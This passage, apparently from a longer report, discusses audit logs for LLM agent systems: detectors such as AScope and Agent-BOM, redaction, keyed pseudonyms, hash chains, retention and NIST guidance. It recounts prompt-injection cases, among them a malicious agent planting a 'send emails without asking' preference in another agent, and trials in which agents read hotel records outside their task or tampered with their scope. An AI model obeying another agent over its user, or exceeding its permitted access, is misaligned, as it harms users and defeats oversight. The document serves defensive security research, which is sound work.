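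A company with only a tool audit log would not have the operating system's records. Cai and colleagues tested AScope under similar conditions, on 645 recorded AgentDojo runs. It flagged 284 of the 288 runs in which an attack succeeded, but also 22.7% of those in which the attack failed. Another detector, AlignmentCheck, flagged the same number of successful attacks but only 9.8% of the failed ones. Every run contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often AScope would flag ordinary work.

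AScope is also slow for a defence. Depending on the model, it took 52 to 197 seconds to analyse a scenario of about 2,000 log entries, and a refund would have gone through by then.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with Agent-BOM, named after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's components. Agent-BOM links a list of each agent's models, tools and stored memories to a record of its goals, reasoning and actions. An audit rule specifies where to start, how to search backward for the cause and forward for the effects, and which conditions count as a violation.

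Researchers reproduced four attacks on OpenClaw, an agent platform, using GPT-5. In one, a malicious agent told another agent to send emails without asking the user, and the second agent stored this instruction as a user preference. When a user later asked for an email, the second agent sent it without asking for confirmation. Agent-BOM traced the email back through the stored memory to the malicious agent's message. An ordinary log of tool calls might have shown only a user asking for an email and an agent sending it.

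The researchers set up the attacks in these case studies and don't report rates of missed attacks or false alarms. Li and colleagues warn that the graph will be incomplete if the agent software doesn't record how it assembles the model's input, uses memory and passes messages.

Both systems intensify the conflict between supporting investigation and hiding privileges. Agent-BOM's graph can include each agent's tools and permission limits, so it resembles the permission table that an intruder would otherwise have to infer. AScope uses a language model to estimate each item's privilege level from its identity, its context and what it does, and looks for control passing from a lower level to a higher one. The defender is then making an inference similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues attributed to intruders. Cai and colleagues don't report how accurate the estimates are. As written, AScope's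 rule would also match the shop's legitimate chat-window refunds.

### Limiting who can read the log

The simplest protection is to let fewer people and programs read the log. Cai and colleagues advise operators to restrict access, and Surapani and colleagues suggest granting it only for a stated purpose. Neither group gives a figure for how much less an intruder would learn, but anyone without access learns nothing from the log, and authorised investigators lose no information.

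A company can also divide the log. The shop could keep the tool, time and outcome of each call in one database, and the agent, requester and parent entry in another, linked only by entry number. An analyst looking for failed payments would need only the first database. An intruder with that analyst's password would see that refunds happen but not which agent issues them, unless the tool's name revealed the agent.

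Keeping the two stores separate slows investigations. An analyst who notices a strange refund has to get permission to open the other store, perhaps while the attack is still going on. Software such as AScope needs constant access to both stores, so its account becomes a good target.

Most agents have no reason to read the audit log, so denying them access, as Zhu and colleagues require, barely hinders an investigation.

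Security agents are an exception, since reading logs is their job. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from NIST, lists them as a possible use case and notes the higher risk that comes with sensitive security data. Such an agent also reads any text that an attacker has put into a log entry. It would be safer to limit the agent to read-only tools and have it report to a person.

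### Hiding details inside the log

Redaction removes or masks parts of an entry. Baig and colleagues put it at the one point that all tool results pass through, so it also covers tools that developers add later. In their test on 500 randomly chosen hotel records, it masked every telephone number, reduced every date of birth to a year, and left no run of six or more characters from any telephone number or email address. It left guests' names visible because hotel staff need them.

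That test covered the results that agents receive, but the same method could protect arguments before they are logged. The method works from column names, so it would miss a telephone number in a column called "notes" and might mask a public switchboard number.

Redaction does little to hide privileges, and it can remove what an investigator needs. If the shop masked amounts, nobody could see that £38 had become £380. Surapani and colleagues mention the option of encrypting selected fields, which would still let an authorised person decrypt the amount. But an analyst can't easily search encrypted amounts for unusual ones.

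Pseudonyms do address privileges, at least in part. The shop could replace each agent's name with a code that changes every week:

code = keyed hash(secret key for the week, agent's name)

Anyone with the key can recompute the codes and identify the agents. Without the key, a reader can tell that the same agent made two calls in one week, but can't connect it to an agent from the week before. The key is essential because with an ordinary hash, an intruder could hash a few likely names, such as "finance agent", and compare the results with the codes. Order numbers hashed without a key can be guessed the same way, because a computer can try every four-digit number almost instantly.

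A pseudonym hides which agent holds a privilege, but the log still shows that some agent holds it. If code 7F3A issues all the refunds and the system has one obvious finance agent, a reader can tell who 7F3A is. The shop would also have to disguise tool names and other clues in the log. Pseudonyms make investigation harder too, because a task that runs past the weekly change of codes appears under two codes, and old entries are much harder to use if the key is lost. The shop should store the key separately from the log, since anyone who steals both can undo the pseudonyms.

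There is little evidence that pseudonyms hide what they replace. In 135 trials, Baig and colleagues replaced hotel names and reservation numbers with session-specific aliases so that the companies running the models would not see the originals. The trials show that agents can work with aliases, but nobody tried to identify the hotels behind them. The closest test of whether changing identifiers hides anything is Dangol's work on network traffic, where fresh identifiers alone did not change how well a classifier recognised tasks.

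### Protecting the record and deciding how long to keep it

Append-only storage keeps an intruder from erasing evidence, because it accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. A hash chain makes changes detectable, by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier ones:

fingerprint(n) = hash(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))

If somebody alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole file could recalculate all of those fingerprints, so the operator needs to keep a recent one somewhere else. BlockA2A, one of the systems that Surapani and colleagues review, anchors agents' records in a shared ledger so that several companies can verify them without relying on one of them to hold the log. BlockA2A doesn't solve how to match entries across those companies.

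These methods don't hide the entries from readers or ensure that they are accurate. Baig and colleagues found a leak logged under the wrong agent's name, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. Surapani and colleagues judge that existing methods give a strong foundation for tamper-resistant records within one organisation, but that matching records across organisations is still unsolved.

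Permanent storage also conflicts with deleting old data. If the shop removes a customer's name from an old entry, the chain no longer matches. The shop can avoid this by encrypting personal details before they enter the chain and deleting the key when the details are no longer needed. Nobody can then read the details, and the chain stays intact.

Deleting old log entries reduces what an intruder can steal, but it mainly hides privileges that agents rarely use. The finance agent issues refunds every day, so a week of entries would identify it as clearly as a year of them.

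Losing old log entries can seriously hinder an investigation. In the email attack that Li and colleagues reproduced, the malicious instruction stayed in an agent's memory until a later task. If the shop had deleted the earlier entries by then, an investigator could trace the email to the instruction in memory but not to the agent that planted it. When several companies are involved, investigators can trace the whole chain only until the first company deletes its logs.

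The law may set a minimum for logging. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep those logs. Surapani and colleagues stress that a system in one of the Act's listed fields isn't automatically high-risk, and that the Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a design.

### What NIST asks of audit trails

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. They also ask how to tie an action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny it later. These were questions for public comment in early 2026, not requirements. Neither question concerns who should be able to read the log.

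If each agent signs what it hands over, an investigator can prove which key approved each step. But the signatures don't prove that the person intended the final action, as Surapani and colleagues explain.

The proposed NIST project would link each agent's actions to its identity and track the prompts and data behind them. It would start with agents inside a company and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not at first cover a case like Unit 42's malicious research assistant. In separate guidance, NIST says agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Binding identities this way would make a log more reliable, both for an investigator and for an intruder who reads it.

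The project is still in development. NCCoE's web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments received, and more are accepted on a rolling basis. The latest addition is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers the use of logs as evidence. Its ten voluntary practices include securing the systems that monitor agents, and collecting and retaining evidence after an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it defines an incident as an action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. A refund request that a stranger relays through another agent would fall outside that definition, but an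 investigator would need much the same records.

### Hiding privileges or enforcing limits

Hiding privileges arguably matters much less than enforcing limits on them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. Several of the attacks on agents needed no secret knowledge. ServiceNow's orchestrator found the powerful agent for Costello, and the smart-lock request went to every agent.

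Baig and colleagues' trials support this view. When the booking tool let an agent name a hotel and checked that the user was entitled to it, the tool allowed all 26 attempts to read a hotel outside the task. After the researchers added an instruction never to do this, there were no leaks in 33 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 10%, and it could change with the next model. When they removed the option to name a hotel, the tool never accepted a request for another one, whatever the agent had read. An intruder who had studied that tool's complete log still couldn't use the tool to make the request. Similarly, if the shop's payment system took the maximum refund from the order record, it would matter less who knew that the finance agent can pay.

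But enforcement has flaws its designers don't know about. In the 12 trials where agents tampered with their scope, the tool worked as intended and the data still leaked. An intruder with a map of privileges can see where such a flaw would be worth looking for. Inside knowledge can also make an attack more likely to succeed, as it did against GPT-4.1 in the tests by Naik and colleagues.

Enforcement doesn't remove the need for a detailed log either. An agent may make a hundred permitted lookups that together reveal far more than its task required. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits this kind of accumulation based on what the task requires, so a company can detect it only by examining the log afterwards. A company that has to keep such a revealing log must also protect it.

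It therefore makes sense to do both, starting with the payment check and with restricted access to the log, which hardly hinders investigators. Pseudonyms are harder to justify at a shop with four agents, where anyone could guess which one issues refunds. A company with hundreds of agents that sends its logs to an outside monitoring firm would benefit more from them. The firm can look for unusual patterns in the pseudonymized logs, while the company can keep the key that links each pseudonym to an agent.
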